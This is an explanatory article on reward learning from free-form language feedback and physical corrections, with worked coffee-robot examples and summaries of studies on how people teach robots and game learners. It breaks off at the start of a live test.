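# Learning reward feature weights from free-form language feedback and corrections

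## Rewards as weighted features, and an utterance as evidence about them

In machine learning and robotics, reward feature weights represent how much a person cares about various measurable properties of a machine's behaviour. A program can learn these weights from the person's comments on how the machine does a task. This is a form of reward learning, which infers people's goals from evidence so that nobody has to write them out as code. Before language, the field mostly used demonstrations, choices between options and physical corrections as evidence, and most language methods reuse the mathematics developed for those.

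### The coffee robot

A common test case is a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee across a table, past a laptop. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, asked people to push such an arm away from the laptop. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, used an arm that delivers a mug near a laptop and a person. The version in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has eight candidate features, including the distances to a fork and a bowl. Three features are enough to show how the method works: the arm's distance from the laptop, its speed, and its height above the table.

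A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions from picking up the mug to putting it down. A *feature* is a number that software can compute from a trajectory, usually by adding up a measurement over all its steps. A *feature weight* is a number for how much the person cares about that feature, positive if she wants more of it and negative if she wants less. Multiply each feature by its weight, add up the products, and the sum is her reward for the trajectory:

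R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + w₃φ₃(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, φ is the list of features and w is the list of weights (many robotics papers write θ for w). The arm's software can compute φ but has no direct access to w, which is a fact about the person.

Suppose that each feature runs from 0 to 1 and that the arm has two ways across the table. The direct path scores 0.2 for distance, 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for height. The detour scores 0.8 for distance, 0.5 for speed because the arm has to slow down for the bend, and 0.3 again for height. For someone with weights of 1 on distance, 2 on speed and −1 on height, the direct path is worth 0.2 + 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.7 and the detour 0.8 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 1.5, so an arm that plans with those weights takes the direct path. If the weight on distance rises to 2 and the others stay the same, the direct path is worth 1.9 and the detour 2.3, so the arm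 takes the detour. The detour scores 0.6 more for distance and 0.4 less for speed, so the arm switches when the distance weight passes two thirds of the speed weight. Multiplying all three weights by ten would not change the choice, because it depends only on their ratios.

The linear form assumes that features trade off at a fixed rate, so an extra bit of clearance is worth as much at a metre from the laptop as at a centimetre, unless the designer designs the feature itself to level off with distance. It also assumes that the list of features contains everything the person cares about. Bajcsy and colleagues explicitly took the list as given.

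### From a choice to a belief about the weights

Since the software cannot observe the weights, it keeps a probability for each set of weights that a person might have. The probabilities it starts from are the *prior*. The *likelihood* is the probability that someone with a particular set of weights would have produced the evidence at hand. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and the result, rescaled to add up to one, is the *posterior*:

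P(w | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | w) × P(w)

The posterior after one piece of evidence becomes the prior for the next. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, updated their estimates this way over successive rounds of a flight-booking game.

The likelihood needs a theory of how people behave, and the usual one is the *Boltzmann-rational model*. People tend to choose what gives them more reward, but they make mistakes, and they make cheap mistakes more often than costly ones:

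P(ξ | w) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ′))

The sum runs over all the trajectories ξ′ that the person could have chosen. The number β sets how reliable she is: at zero she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, trace the model to maximum-entropy methods in machine learning and to cognitive scientists' models of human behaviour. Lin and colleagues set β to infinity for their game because players referred mainly to the best flight on offer, but that setting would be risky for a person physically correcting a robot arm.

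This example applies the two formulas to only three possible users, all equally likely at first. The person is offered both paths and picks the detour. The calculations below use β = 5.

| Possible user | Weights (distance, speed, height) | Reward, direct path | Reward, detour | Chance of picking the detour | Probability after the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 1, 2, −1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 27% | 13% |
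| Protective of the laptop | 2, 2, −1 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 88% | 43% |
| Dislikes fast motion | 0, −1, −1 | −1.2 | −0.8 | 88% | 43% |

Choosing the detour is strong evidence that the person is not the user in a hurry. It doesn't distinguish between the other two users, even though one of them doesn't care about the laptop. The detour took the arm farther from the laptop but also slowed it down, and either change could explain the choice. Even a hundred such choices wouldn't help, because both users prefer the detour by exactly the same margin. The choice also gives no information about the weight on height, because height was equal on both paths.

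The tie would matter as soon as someone cleared the laptop away, because one of these users would then want the arm to move quickly and the other would still want it to move slowly.

A full demonstration is ambiguous in the same way. Hwang and colleagues show a single demonstrated path that fits a wish to stay near the human, a wish to avoid the laptop, both, or just a liking for curved motion. Their simulated users could like, dislike or ignore each of five features, which gives 242 different preferences. Demonstrations in well-chosen layouts, for example with a slow path close to the laptop, would distinguish between such explanations, but people find them hard to provide.

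### Learning from a push

Physical corrections are the type of feedback most similar to spoken corrections, and several systems for language start from the update rule that Bajcsy and colleagues derived for physical ones. Before that work, a robot usually treated a push as a disturbance, so it gave way and then returned to its plan when the person let go. Bajcsy and colleagues treated the push as evidence that the robot had planned with the wrong weights.

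Their method has four steps. The software takes the force of the push and spreads it smoothly along the planned trajectory, with the two ends held fixed, which yields a guess at the trajectory the person wanted. It computes the features of that trajectory and of the original plan. It changes the weights in proportion to the difference, and then it plans the rest of the motion again with the new weights. In symbols, with ξ_H for the trajectory the person seems to want and ξ_R for the robot's plan, the third step is

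w_new = w_old + α (φ(ξ_H) − φ(ξ_R))

where α sets the size of the step. The rule follows from the two formulas above. The likelihood is a Boltzmann model with an added penalty for effort, since people avoid large pushes. The prior is a bell curve around the initial weights. After an approximation to the denominator, the most probable weights are those that maximise w · (φ(ξ_H) − φ(ξ_R)), summed over all pushes so far, minus a penalty for straying from the initial guess. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update. It treats each push as a separate piece of evidence, an assumption that *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) replaces by learning from the whole series.

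Ten people tried the method on a seven-jointed arm, in tasks where the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed over the laptop. They used less force and spent less time correcting than with an arm that gave way and then returned to its plan. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other arm, but their ratings of predictability were about the same. The experimenters had fixed the goal and shown it to participants beforehand, and each task had only one weight to learn, so there was little chance of crediting a push to the wrong feature.

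With more than one weight, a correction can change a weight the person didn't mean to change. For example, the coffee arm starts with the weights of the user in a hurry (1, 2, −1), α is 1, and someone pushes the arm from the direct path onto the detour. The push raises the distance feature by 0.6 and lowers the speed feature by 0.4, so the new weights are 1.6, 1.6 and −1. The arm now takes the detour, as the person wanted, but the update has also cut the weight on speed by a fifth, which she may not have wanted.

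Losey and colleagues studied this side effect with twelve people and two tasks. In one task the arm carried its cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. They compared the rule above with a variant that changes only the weight of the feature that moved most. In the coffee example, the variant would raise the distance weight to 1.6 and leave the speed weight at 2. In the study, the variant produced fewer updates in the wrong direction, and it ended with better weights when both height and angle needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, the variant protected the angle but left the height further from the target than the ordinary rule did. Picking the largest change is a guess about what the person meant, and the force of her hand gives little other evidence of her intent.

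### What a sentence adds, and what it leaves open

If the person who picked the detour also says "stay farther from the laptop", she has named the feature and the direction, which her choice left unsettled. Bayes' rule handles the remark like any other evidence, provided the software has an estimate of how likely each user would be to make it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability is one in ten for the user in a hurry, one in two for the protective user, and one in fifty for the user who dislikes fast motion. Multiplying these by the probabilities in the last column of the table and rescaling raises the probability of the protective user from 43 to about 91 per cent, which breaks a tie that a hundred repetitions of the same choice could not.

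Some experimental evidence supports this. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) simulated an arm that often had to move away from its goal to avoid an obstacle, so a push for safety could change two features at once. A learner that used both pushes and speech ended with less than half the weight error of one that used only pushes. The user was also simulated, and the result covers six phrasings.

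The speaker still has not said how far is far enough, or how much speed the arm may give up for the extra distance. Suppose a third path, wide and slow, scores 1.0 for distance, 0.2 for speed and 0.3 for height. With weights of 2, 2 and −1, the arm chooses the ordinary detour, by 2.3 to 2.1. With weights of 4, 2 and −1, it chooses the wide path, by 4.1 to 3.9. Someone with either set of weights could sincerely have said "stay farther from the laptop".

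Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 utterances from pairs of people playing the booking game. Some players tried to spell out everything they wanted in a flight, but the trade-offs between the features were still ambiguous. Shorter remarks may not even identify which feature the speaker means. Hwang and colleagues point out that "stay away" alone could refer to the laptop, the table or the human.

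She also hasn't said when the wish applies. It may hold only while the mug is full, only for this laptop, or for anything that coffee would ruin. A weight on "distance from the laptop" applies wherever there is a laptop, so whoever chooses that feature decides when the wish applies without asking her.

### From single commands to lasting preferences

The idea of turning words into rewards came from work on robot commands. Earlier systems translated a command into a sequence of actions, which often failed once the furniture moved. MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, instead translated it into a reward function, learning the translation from commands paired with demonstrations. A planner could then work out the actions for a new room or for a robot with a different set of actions. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs*, a later paper in the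 same line, describes the approach as machine translation from English into logical formulas that also serve as rewards. Each of these rewards covers only what one command asked for. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, contrasted this with their own aim of learning a teacher's general preferences from remarks in any form. Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". An assistant that only follows instructions books that flight, while one that learns rewards also becomes somewhat more confident that the traveller likes JetBlue, and can use this next month when different flights are on offer.

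### What a designer has to decide

The designer of this second sort of learner needs to know roughly what people say when their wording is unrestricted. The learner also needs a way to classify each remark as praise or criticism, an instruction, or a general description, because each kind informs the weights differently. "Good job" is the hardest to link to a specific feature, so it needs a separate policy. The designer must also decide whether a correction changes only the current motion or permanently changes the weights. If it changes the weights, the learner must translate words like "farther" and "slower" into mathematical constraints on them.

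The designer can also treat the speaker's choice of words as evidence, or infer the remark's meaning and the weights together, using a physical push as further evidence when there is one. If the person cares about something missing from the feature list, the list has to change. The learner may also credit a remark to the wrong feature, and someone has to notice. This mistake is hard to spot in the coffee example, because an arm that has learned to avoid the laptop and an arm that has learned to go slowly take the same path round the table. Only a test in a different layout would tell them apart.

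## What people say when they teach in their own words

Many systems that learn from people accept feedback only in a fixed form, such as "good" and "bad" buttons or a list of commands. The main record of what people say without such limits comes from a game that Sumers and colleagues ran with human teachers and human learners, so a machine learner's limitations couldn't shape the teachers' wording.

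### A teaching game with free chat

The researchers recruited 208 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paired each learner with a teacher. The learner steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each, but only the teacher could see the values. Each level had 20 shapes, five in each corner, and the learner had eight seconds, which was long enough to reach only one corner. The teacher could then type as many messages as they liked before the pair moved on to a new level with different shapes. Each of the 104 pairs played ten levels, and both players earned a bonus that rose with the learner's score.

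The researchers gave each teacher artificial preferences, using one of 36 schemes in which a shape's colour decided whether it gained or lost points and its outline decided how many. Under one scheme, pink squares were worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles only 1 to 3. Because the researchers knew the true weights, they could check what a learner had inferred. The design also made teaching easier than it would be at home, because a teacher could read her assigned preferences off the screen and put them into two or three words.

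Sumers and colleagues sorted the feedback into three kinds. They call the last one imperative feedback.

| Kind of remark | What it is about | Example from the game | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What the learner just did | "Keep it up excellent" | 63% |
| Description | What is good or bad in general | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | 34% |
| Instruction | An action the learner should have taken | "Top left would have been better" | 6% |

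An episode is one level and the chat after it. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a teacher could send several messages of different kinds after a level. The paper reports 1,040 messages, exactly 104 pairs times ten episodes, so it seems to count everything a teacher typed after one level as a single message.

To count each type of utterance, the researchers labelled 685 utterances from pilot games, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in them, and ran it on the full set. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, was 0.86 out of a possible 1. That is good enough to establish that evaluations were much more common than descriptions. The 6 per cent figure for instructions is less certain, because a small number of misclassified utterances could change it noticeably.

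Sumers and colleagues explain that instructions were so rare because spelling out the best of the 124 combinations of shapes a learner could end up with on a level takes more effort than saying which shapes are good. The timing of the chat probably mattered too. By the time a teacher could type "top left would have been better", the level was over and the next one had different shapes in its corners, though a remark about light-blue squares would still be useful.

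### How the feedback changed as learners improved

Teachers mostly started with descriptions and moved to evaluations as the learners' scores rose. Sumers and colleagues compare this to *scaffolding*, a term from educational research for early support that a teacher withdraws as the pupil improves. Learners need descriptions at first because "good job" is little help to someone who is still guessing. They no longer need them once they know which shapes are worth collecting.

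On the sixth level the learners scored poorly, and the teachers went back to describing. Only the colours and outlines differed between pairs on a given level, so an awkward layout of values would have affected every pair. The teachers' return to describing is evidence that they were reacting to how the learner was doing. If they had stopped because they were tired of typing explanations, they would have been unlikely to start again on a bad level. But this is only one level, and the researchers didn't vary the difficulty on purpose.

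The proportions in the table therefore depend partly on the learners, who were people and picked up a colour scheme within a few rounds. Teachers would presumably keep giving descriptions for longer to a program that learned more slowly, and would mostly praise one that had learned nearly everything.

### Talking while the robot is still moving

*How people talk when teaching a robot* (Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues, 2009) studied unscripted sessions in which one person at a time talked to a robotic dinosaur while it chose toy buildings to knock down. People often spoke before the dinosaur had finished. The paper divides their speech into *direction*, which comes before an action, *guidance*, which comes while the robot is showing what it intends to do, and *feedback*, which comes after the action. The chat corpus contains only feedback in this sense, because teachers in the game could write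 only after the learner had finished.

The timing of a remark changes what it refers to. If someone says "no" as the dinosaur turns towards a building, she means the building it is about to hit. If she says it a moment later, she means the one it has just knocked over. Software that always attaches a remark to the last completed action would get the first case wrong.

Kim and colleagues also found that people changed what they said according to how well the robot had done so far. But reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards, usually assume that the same action in the same situation earns the same reward, whatever happened earlier. If someone cheers a mediocre choice because the last three were worse, a program that ignores the earlier choices will overrate this one.

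*Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, August 2026) found the same habit in writing. The researchers showed 34 people six videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot cleaned a room without knocking over vases, and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. After each video, people wrote down how they would help the robot learn the task better, which produced 204 answers. Some judged the robot against its own past ("the robots aim has improved a lot") and others against the task ("it fails to even touch the box"). Only judgements against the task can safely go into a fixed reward. The participants knew that the robot would never react to their answers. The researchers chose this because they think that people in live studies adapt their teaching to the robot's flaws. However, it means that the answers are plans for teaching and may differ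 from what the same people would say out loud.

In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) recorded and quantified the live speech of 42 people directing a "trainee robot" as it sorted twelve items of clothing into four baskets. The researchers hadn't told participants beforehand that the robot would be a professional actor in mirrored sunglasses. With 26 of the participants, the actor deliberately made mistakes with six of the items, most often by dropping one in the wrong basket.

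The participants produced 5,800 utterances, or about 138 each. Of everything said in the room, including by the actor and the researcher, 41 per cent were statements, 26 per cent questions, 13 per cent affirmations and 8 per cent fillers such as "uh" and "ok". These categories are grammatical and don't correspond to evaluations, descriptions and instructions. Some instructions were phrased as questions, such as "could you put this in the basket to your left". As with the dinosaur, people sometimes stepped in early. One said "No, not that one" when the actor was about to drop an item in the wrong place.

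Instructions were rare in the chat game, but the participants' whole job in the laundry task was to give them, so a designer can't expect the 6 per cent figure from one setting to hold in another. The laundry task is probably the better guide to when people will speak to the coffee arm from the previous section, which moves slowly enough for someone to interrupt it. It is less useful for learning about lasting preferences, because participants read the correct basket for each item off a screen.

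### When telling works better than showing

Descriptions are the remarks most directly about feature weights, but they work only if the speaker can put her preference into words. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters with a new version of the game. Each object was worth +1 or −1, and the eight kinds of object differed in colour (blue or pink), outline (square or triangle) and fill (solid or hollow). After each level, some teachers sent chat messages, while others replayed the level as the learner watched.

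In the first experiment, which 208 pairs completed, the researchers varied how complicated the rule was. The simplest rules used one feature, such as everything blue being good. Intermediate rules combined two features, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and the hardest needed all three. At the end, the learners had to give the value of each of the eight kinds.

Learners who had read messages gave more correct answers than learners who had watched demonstrations, and the gap grew with the complexity of the rule. The published regression coefficients imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rules, about 2.3 times as high for the intermediate rules, and about 3.6 times as high for the hardest. Both groups did worse as the rules got harder. People who watched demonstrations also tended to settle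 on a simpler rule than the true one, though the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.045). For instance, someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good and nothing else is.

The intermediate rule is also a problem for the weighted sum in the previous section. No weights on "pink" and "filled" can make filled pink and hollow blue shapes good while the other two combinations are bad. In a weighted sum, filling in a shape changes its value by the same amount whatever its colour, but under this rule the change must be positive for pink shapes and negative for blue ones. A person can state the rule in six words, but the learner can represent it only if the designer has included a feature for the combination.

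The second experiment, which 284 pairs completed, tested why language had worked. Some teachers could no longer see each object's colour, outline or fill, only its position and whether it was good or bad. This barely worsened their demonstrations, because a teacher can collect the good objects without knowing what they look like to the learner. Across all conditions, 75 per cent of demonstrations earned the maximum points for the level.

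Teaching by chat got much worse when teachers couldn't see the features. These teachers described places and actions instead, with messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative". They typed more than the other teachers, but their learners understood the rule less well. Even with the simplest rules, these pairs scored lower than the pairs who used demonstrations. One teacher listed the value of every object on every level, so chat could convey the information, but hardly anyone was willing to do that much work. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), an earlier study with almost the same title, also found that demonstration was more robust than explanation when teacher and learner perceive different things.

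A person talking to a robot may be in a similar position to those teachers. She sees a mug and a laptop, while the software has a list of measurements. She can ask for more distance from the laptop because that feature has an everyday name. If the feature that matters is the rate at which the arm's acceleration changes, she will probably talk about a particular moment or movement ("don't do that bit at the corner"), and the software must infer what was wrong with it. The original chat game avoided this difficulty because its colours and shapes were easy to name, which very likely helped descriptions to reach 34 per cent.

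Demonstration also has a drawback for the learner. With the intermediate rules, teachers who demonstrated rated the game as easy, but their learners rated it as hard. The learners in these experiments couldn't ask questions, and a robot that can might recover some of what a vague message leaves out.

### Habits that a parser has to cope with

Here, a parser is the part of the software that identifies which features a remark is about and whether the speaker is for or against them. The way people talk makes both tasks harder than the tidy examples above suggest.

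Teachers in the chat game often wrote only a fragment, such as "pink circles" or "top left". Neither contains a word for good or bad, so a tool that relies on such words would score them as neutral and learn nothing. In the game, teachers nearly always meant these fragments as recommendations. In other settings a fragment can be a warning. Someone who shouts "the laptop!" at the coffee arm means that the arm should keep away from the laptop.

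**Polite words and fillers** can look like approval. The laundry participants said "please" 420 times on items where the actor made a mistake and 244 times on the others, and "sorry" 31 times against 15. Some blamed their own instructions for the actor's errors. One participant laughed and leaned forward at the first mistake, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok". Barnard and colleagues found that reactions generally faded in this way, and suggest that people had accepted the errors or given up. A program that measures how bad a mistake was by the strength of the reaction would rate the later mistakes as less serious.

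A single message in the chat game could contain both praise and a description. Sumers and colleagues split the text at punctuation marks, which deals with many of these cases. This method would have trouble with one of the answers that Hilpert and colleagues collected, in which someone wanted to encourage "shorter, more precise movements" because the arm had sometimes moved dramatically sideways. Splitting at the comma would separate two adjectives that belong together, and the reason for the request follows it in the same sentence.

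**Frustration.** Some learners in the chat game ignored the messages, and their annoyed teachers complained. These complaints were about being ignored but could be mistaken for harsh criticism of the last level. In the laundry task, people whose instructions had failed raised their voices, added detail or said which basket they did *not* mean, as in "not the one far from you". A parser that searches only for place names would pick the wrong basket from that phrase. Another participant did the job for the actor, which leaves the software no correction to learn from.

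**Some remarks have nothing to do with the weights.** Some teachers in the chat game misunderstood the task or typed irrelevant messages. Sumers and colleagues left these in because real users will do the same. With spoken feedback, the software must also determine whether a remark was meant for it. *Everything Counts* (2025) analyses an exchange in which a man talked to a robot with other people present. When he addressed the robot, he paused briefly first, then spoke louder, more clearly and slightly more slowly. The robot still interrupted him with "what", apparently in response to something he had said earlier. Cues like loudness and pauses could help a parser leave out the rest of the conversation.

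A remark can also be relevant to the task without concerning any feature weight. In the study by Hilpert and colleagues, some people wanted to change the robot, for instance by giving it a hand that could grip the medicine. Others wanted to change the room ("i wouldnt have that many vases"). Some would have deliberately said nothing, either because the robot had mastered the task or because they wanted it to work things out alone. A parser can't distinguish this deliberate silence from the silence of a person who has stopped watching.

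**Differences between speakers.** Reactions to the same sort of error in the laundry task ranged from loud laughter to no visible response. *How do people talk with a robot?* (2009), a preliminary analysis of conversations with a robotic receptionist in a university building, found that users varied greatly in how closely they followed the norms of human conversation. Such differences matter even in a small game with nine colour-and-shape combinations. When Sumers and colleagues trained a neural network on their corpus, it did much better with remarks drawn from many teachers than with a series from one teacher, possibly because one person's habits of speech can mislead it repeatedly. A household robot would usually be in the second situation, because the same few people would talk to it every day.

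## Sorting an utterance and updating the weights

People wrote the messages in the chat game for other people, and Sumers and colleagues then built programs that could learn from the same kind of message. Their method uses *aspect-based sentiment analysis*, which researchers first developed for product reviews, where one sentence may praise a phone's battery and criticise its screen. It reduces each remark to a *sentiment score* and a *target vector*. The score is a signed number for how positive or negative the words are, and the vector lists the features that the remark concerns, with an amount for each. The program then looks for feature weights that would explain the scores. For example, if a teacher sounded pleased with a haul of pink squares, pink squares are probably worth something to her.

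### From a message to a target vector

The program splits the message at punctuation marks and treats each piece as a separate utterance. It then labels each utterance as an evaluation, an instruction or a description, with the same classifier that the researchers used to count the kinds of remark. The label determines where the program looks for the features.

If the label is "evaluation", as for "good job", the target vector is the count of each feature over the trajectory the learner has just taken. In the game, this is the number of objects of each kind that the learner collected.

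If the label is "instruction", as for "top left would have been better", the program finds the actions the words refer to and counts the features those actions would have brought. Sumers and colleagues call this an open research problem in complex settings. In their game, every instruction referred to a cluster of objects, so the program only had to find phrases naming a corner and count everything in it.

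If the label is "description", as for "pink squares are good", the past trajectory plays no part. The program matches the words against a hand-written list of synonyms, which links "magenta" and "violet" to pink, and enters a 1 for each feature that the teacher mentioned and a 0 for every other. In symbols, with f for the target vector, u for the utterance and ξ for the past trajectory:

f = φ(ξ) for an evaluation

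f = φ(G(u)) for an instruction

f = I(u) for a description

Here φ counts features as before, G(u) is the set of actions the utterance names, and I(u) is the list of ones and zeros.

Finally, the program rescales f so that its entries add up to one. Otherwise, the vector for praise of a five-object haul would be five times as large as the vector for a description of one kind of object. Rescaling also discards the number of objects the learner picked up, so the program in effect treats the sentiment score as the average value of an object in the haul.

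Sumers and colleagues computed the score with VADER, a rule-based tool designed for social media posts. VADER rates a text from −1 to 1, and they multiplied the result by 30, which worked best of the factors they tried.

| Utterance | Kind | Features in the target vector | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | Evaluation | Those of the objects the learner collected | +17 |
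| "Not a good move" | Evaluation | Those of the objects the learner collected | −10 |
| "Top left would have been better" | Instruction | Those of the objects in the top left corner | +17 |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Description | Blue squares | +13 |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | Description | Yellow | −16 |

VADER measures how positive the words are, so "keep it up excellent" scores higher than the statement that light-blue squares are high valued, even though that statement gives more information about how many points something is worth.

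### The regression

The program treats the score as a noisy measurement of reward:

ζ ~ N(f · w, σ²)

The sentiment score ζ follows a normal distribution centred on f · w, the same weighted sum as in the reward formula for trajectories. The variance σ² sets how far scores usually stray from that sum. The model assumes that the teacher's tone reflects the value of whatever she is talking about, with some error. It therefore needs no comparison between trajectories, unlike the Boltzmann-rational model, which treats a choice or a push as a preference for one trajectory over another.

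Before the first remark, the program gives each weight a mean of 0 and a variance of 25. That corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 and puts about 95 per cent of the probability between −10 and 10, the range of values that players saw in the practice level. The noise variance is 0.5 for every remark, again a value that Sumers and colleagues found by search. Since the prior and the noise are both bell curves, Bayes' rule gives another bell curve, with an exact formula for its centre:

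new mean = old mean + k (ζ − f · old mean)

k = Σf / (f · Σf + σ²)

The matrix Σ records how uncertain each weight is and how errors in different weights are correlated. The bracketed term in the upper line is the difference between the score and the current weights' prediction, so a remark whose score matches the prediction leaves the weights unchanged. The vector k distributes this difference among the features, with more going to those that have a large entry in f or a weight that is still very uncertain.

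For the first remark the formula becomes simpler, because the means are zero and the uncertainties are equal:

w = 25 ζ f / (25 |f|² + 0.5)

where |f|² is the sum of the squared entries of f. Suppose that there are just two features, pink squares and blue circles, and that a teacher's first remark gets a score of 15. The table shows what the program would believe after each of three possible remarks.

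| First remark | f (pink squares, blue circles) | Mean weights | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good job", after a haul of three pink squares and one blue circle | 0.75, 0.25 | 17.4, 5.8 | 1.8, 4.8 |
| "Pink squares are good" | 1, 0 | 14.7, 0 | 0.7, 5.0 |
| "Top left would have been better", about a corner with three pink squares and two blue circles | 0.6, 0.4 | 16.7, 11.1 | 2.9, 4.2 |

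For "good job", |f|² is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625, so the denominator is 16.125. Dividing 25 × 15 by 16.125 gives 23.3, and multiplying 23.3 by 0.75 and by 0.25 gives the two weights.

### How credit spreads to whatever was there

"Pink squares are good" doesn't change the weight on blue circles, whereas "Good job" raises it to 5.8 only because the haul contained one. The teacher may well dislike blue circles and still praise the haul, since three pink squares at 9 points each and one blue circle at −5 total 22 points.

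The vague praise also raises the weight on pink squares more than the remark that names them does. In the regression, the weights must average about 15 over the whole haul. The prior keeps the weight on blue circles closer to zero, so the weight on pink squares must exceed 15 to compensate. The standard deviation is a better guide to which remark was more informative. For pink squares, it is 1.8 points after "good job" and 0.7 after the description.

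Repeating the same praise for the same haul hardly helps, because it only moves the weights from 17.4 and 5.8 to 17.7 and 5.9, and their ratio stays at three to one. Feedback on a different haul helps much more. If the learner next collects one pink square and three blue circles, and the teacher types "not a good move" with a score of −10, the weights become 25.6 and −20.7, which both have the right sign.

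The learners in the game vary which objects they collect, because before each level the learner draws a set of weights at random from its current belief and picks the best combination of objects under those weights. After the first "good job", about one draw in nine has a negative weight on blue circles, and the learner then avoids them. How quickly it corrects misplaced credit therefore depends on which objects appear together on later levels and on whether the teacher comments on the result.

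Weights such as 25.6 are far outside the range of −10 to 10, but this does no direct harm because the learner's choice depends only on the ratios between weights. The mismatch between tone and points can still cause errors when the learner combines different kinds of remarks. Suppose the teacher says "good job" about the original haul and then adds "pink squares are good", again with a score of 15. The weight on pink squares falls from 17.4 to 15.3, and the weight on blue circles rises from 5.8 to 10.6, although no human listener would take the second remark as praise for blue circles. This happens because the regression had given pink squares a weight above 15. A score of exactly 15 for pink squares alone lowers that weight and shifts some of the earlier praise to the circles.

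Instructions spread credit in the same way, over everything in the corner. They also imply a comparison with what the learner did, but the rule uses only the corner's contents. Suppose the learner had collected three pink squares and one blue circle when the teacher said that top left, with three squares and two circles, would have been better. The only difference is the extra circle, which suggests that blue circles are good. The update for physical pushes uses the difference between two trajectories, so it would give blue circles all the credit. The regression gives pink squares 16.7 and blue circles 11.1.

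The coffee arm could also learn the wrong weights from praise. Its detour scored 0.8 for distance from the laptop, 0.5 for speed and 0.3 for height. After rescaling, a "good job" with a score of 15 would give weights of about 18.6, 11.6 and 7.0, so height would get a positive weight even if the person disliked it and praised the detour only for its distance. In the game, a count of zero means the learner picked up none of that object, but a robot's designer often chooses the zero point. Measuring height down from the ceiling instead of up from the table would reverse what the same praise teaches about height.

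The method also assumes that praise is a rating of the objects in the haul. Sumers and colleagues mention that teachers might instead react to the preferences the learner's behaviour seems to show. Such a teacher might say "good job" about a poor haul if the learner had clearly understood that pink is good but had run out of time.

### Literal, pragmatic and trained learners

The program described so far is the *literal* learner. Sumers and colleagues compared it with two others.

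The *pragmatic* learner adds two assumptions from the unstated rules of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described. One rule is to say no more than necessary, so a teacher who types only "pink circles" has probably left out "are good". The learner therefore uses a score of +15 when VADER finds no sentiment in a remark.

The literal learner gives the fragment "pink circles" a score of zero, which is worse than ignoring it. The learner treats the zero as evidence that pink circles are worth nothing, and the standard deviation of their weight shrinks from 5 to 0.7. If the teacher then says that pink circles are good, and that remark scores 15, the weight rises only to 7.4. Without the fragment, it would have reached 14.7.

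Grice's other rule is to be relevant. If teachers mention the features that matter, the ones they leave out are probably no use. So after each update, the pragmatic learner makes a second one, with a score of −30, for all the features the first did not involve. Sumers and colleagues describe this as a gradual decay, but it can be steep at first. In the two-feature example, with the same noise variance, "pink squares are good" would lower the weight on blue circles from 0 to about −29. The rule as stated makes no exception for criticism, so after "not a good move" it lowers the weights for everything the learner did *not* collect, which is unlikely to be what the teacher meant. These are rules of thumb, and a fuller account would model how the speaker chooses her words.

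The *inference network* is a small neural network that takes in a message and the feature counts of the past trajectory and estimates the teacher's nine weights. It has no synonym list, sentiment tool or labels for kinds of remark. It turns each word into 30 numbers and averages these across the message, which loses the word order, then passes the average and the feature counts through one layer of 128 units. Sumers and colleagues trained it on games between people, using the squared difference between its estimates and the true weights as the error.

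Most human learners had scored well, so a network trained on all the games might learn that whatever the learner collected is good. To prevent this, the researchers discarded successful episodes until there were equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful ones, which left 388 episodes from 98 teachers. They then rewrote each episode for all 36 reward schemes, swapping the colours and shapes in the message, the trajectory and the weights together. This gives nearly 14,000 versions (388 × 36) and stops the network from memorising that pink is good, since pink is good under some schemes and bad under others. The researchers tested the network only on teachers and schemes that were not in its training data.

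The program treats the network's output in each round as a noisy measurement of each weight, always with a noise variance of 0.5, and combines the measurements across rounds using Bayes' rule. It updates each feature's weight separately, so it doesn't record when one weight must be lower if another is higher.

The researchers examined the trained network's outputs and found that it had learned something like the split between descriptions and evaluations without any labels. Words for colours and shapes changed the matching weights regardless of what the learner had collected, while praise and criticism changed the weights of the objects it had collected. However, the network handled descriptions with negative sentiment badly.

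Sumers and colleagues compare training the network to preparing a cleaning robot at the factory so that it can later adapt to its owner. The training requires the true weights of many teachers. Researchers know these weights in a game where they assign the preferences, but nobody can observe them directly in a real household. The literal learner doesn't need this data, but someone has to write a new word list for each task.

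### The live test

Sumers and colleagues recruited another 148 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, and paired 46 with the literal learner, 47 with the pragmatic learner and 55 with the network. The participants taught by chat over the same ten levels as before. The researchers measured the learner's score as a percentage of the highest possible score, averaged over all ten levels, including the early ones on which it knew almost nothing.

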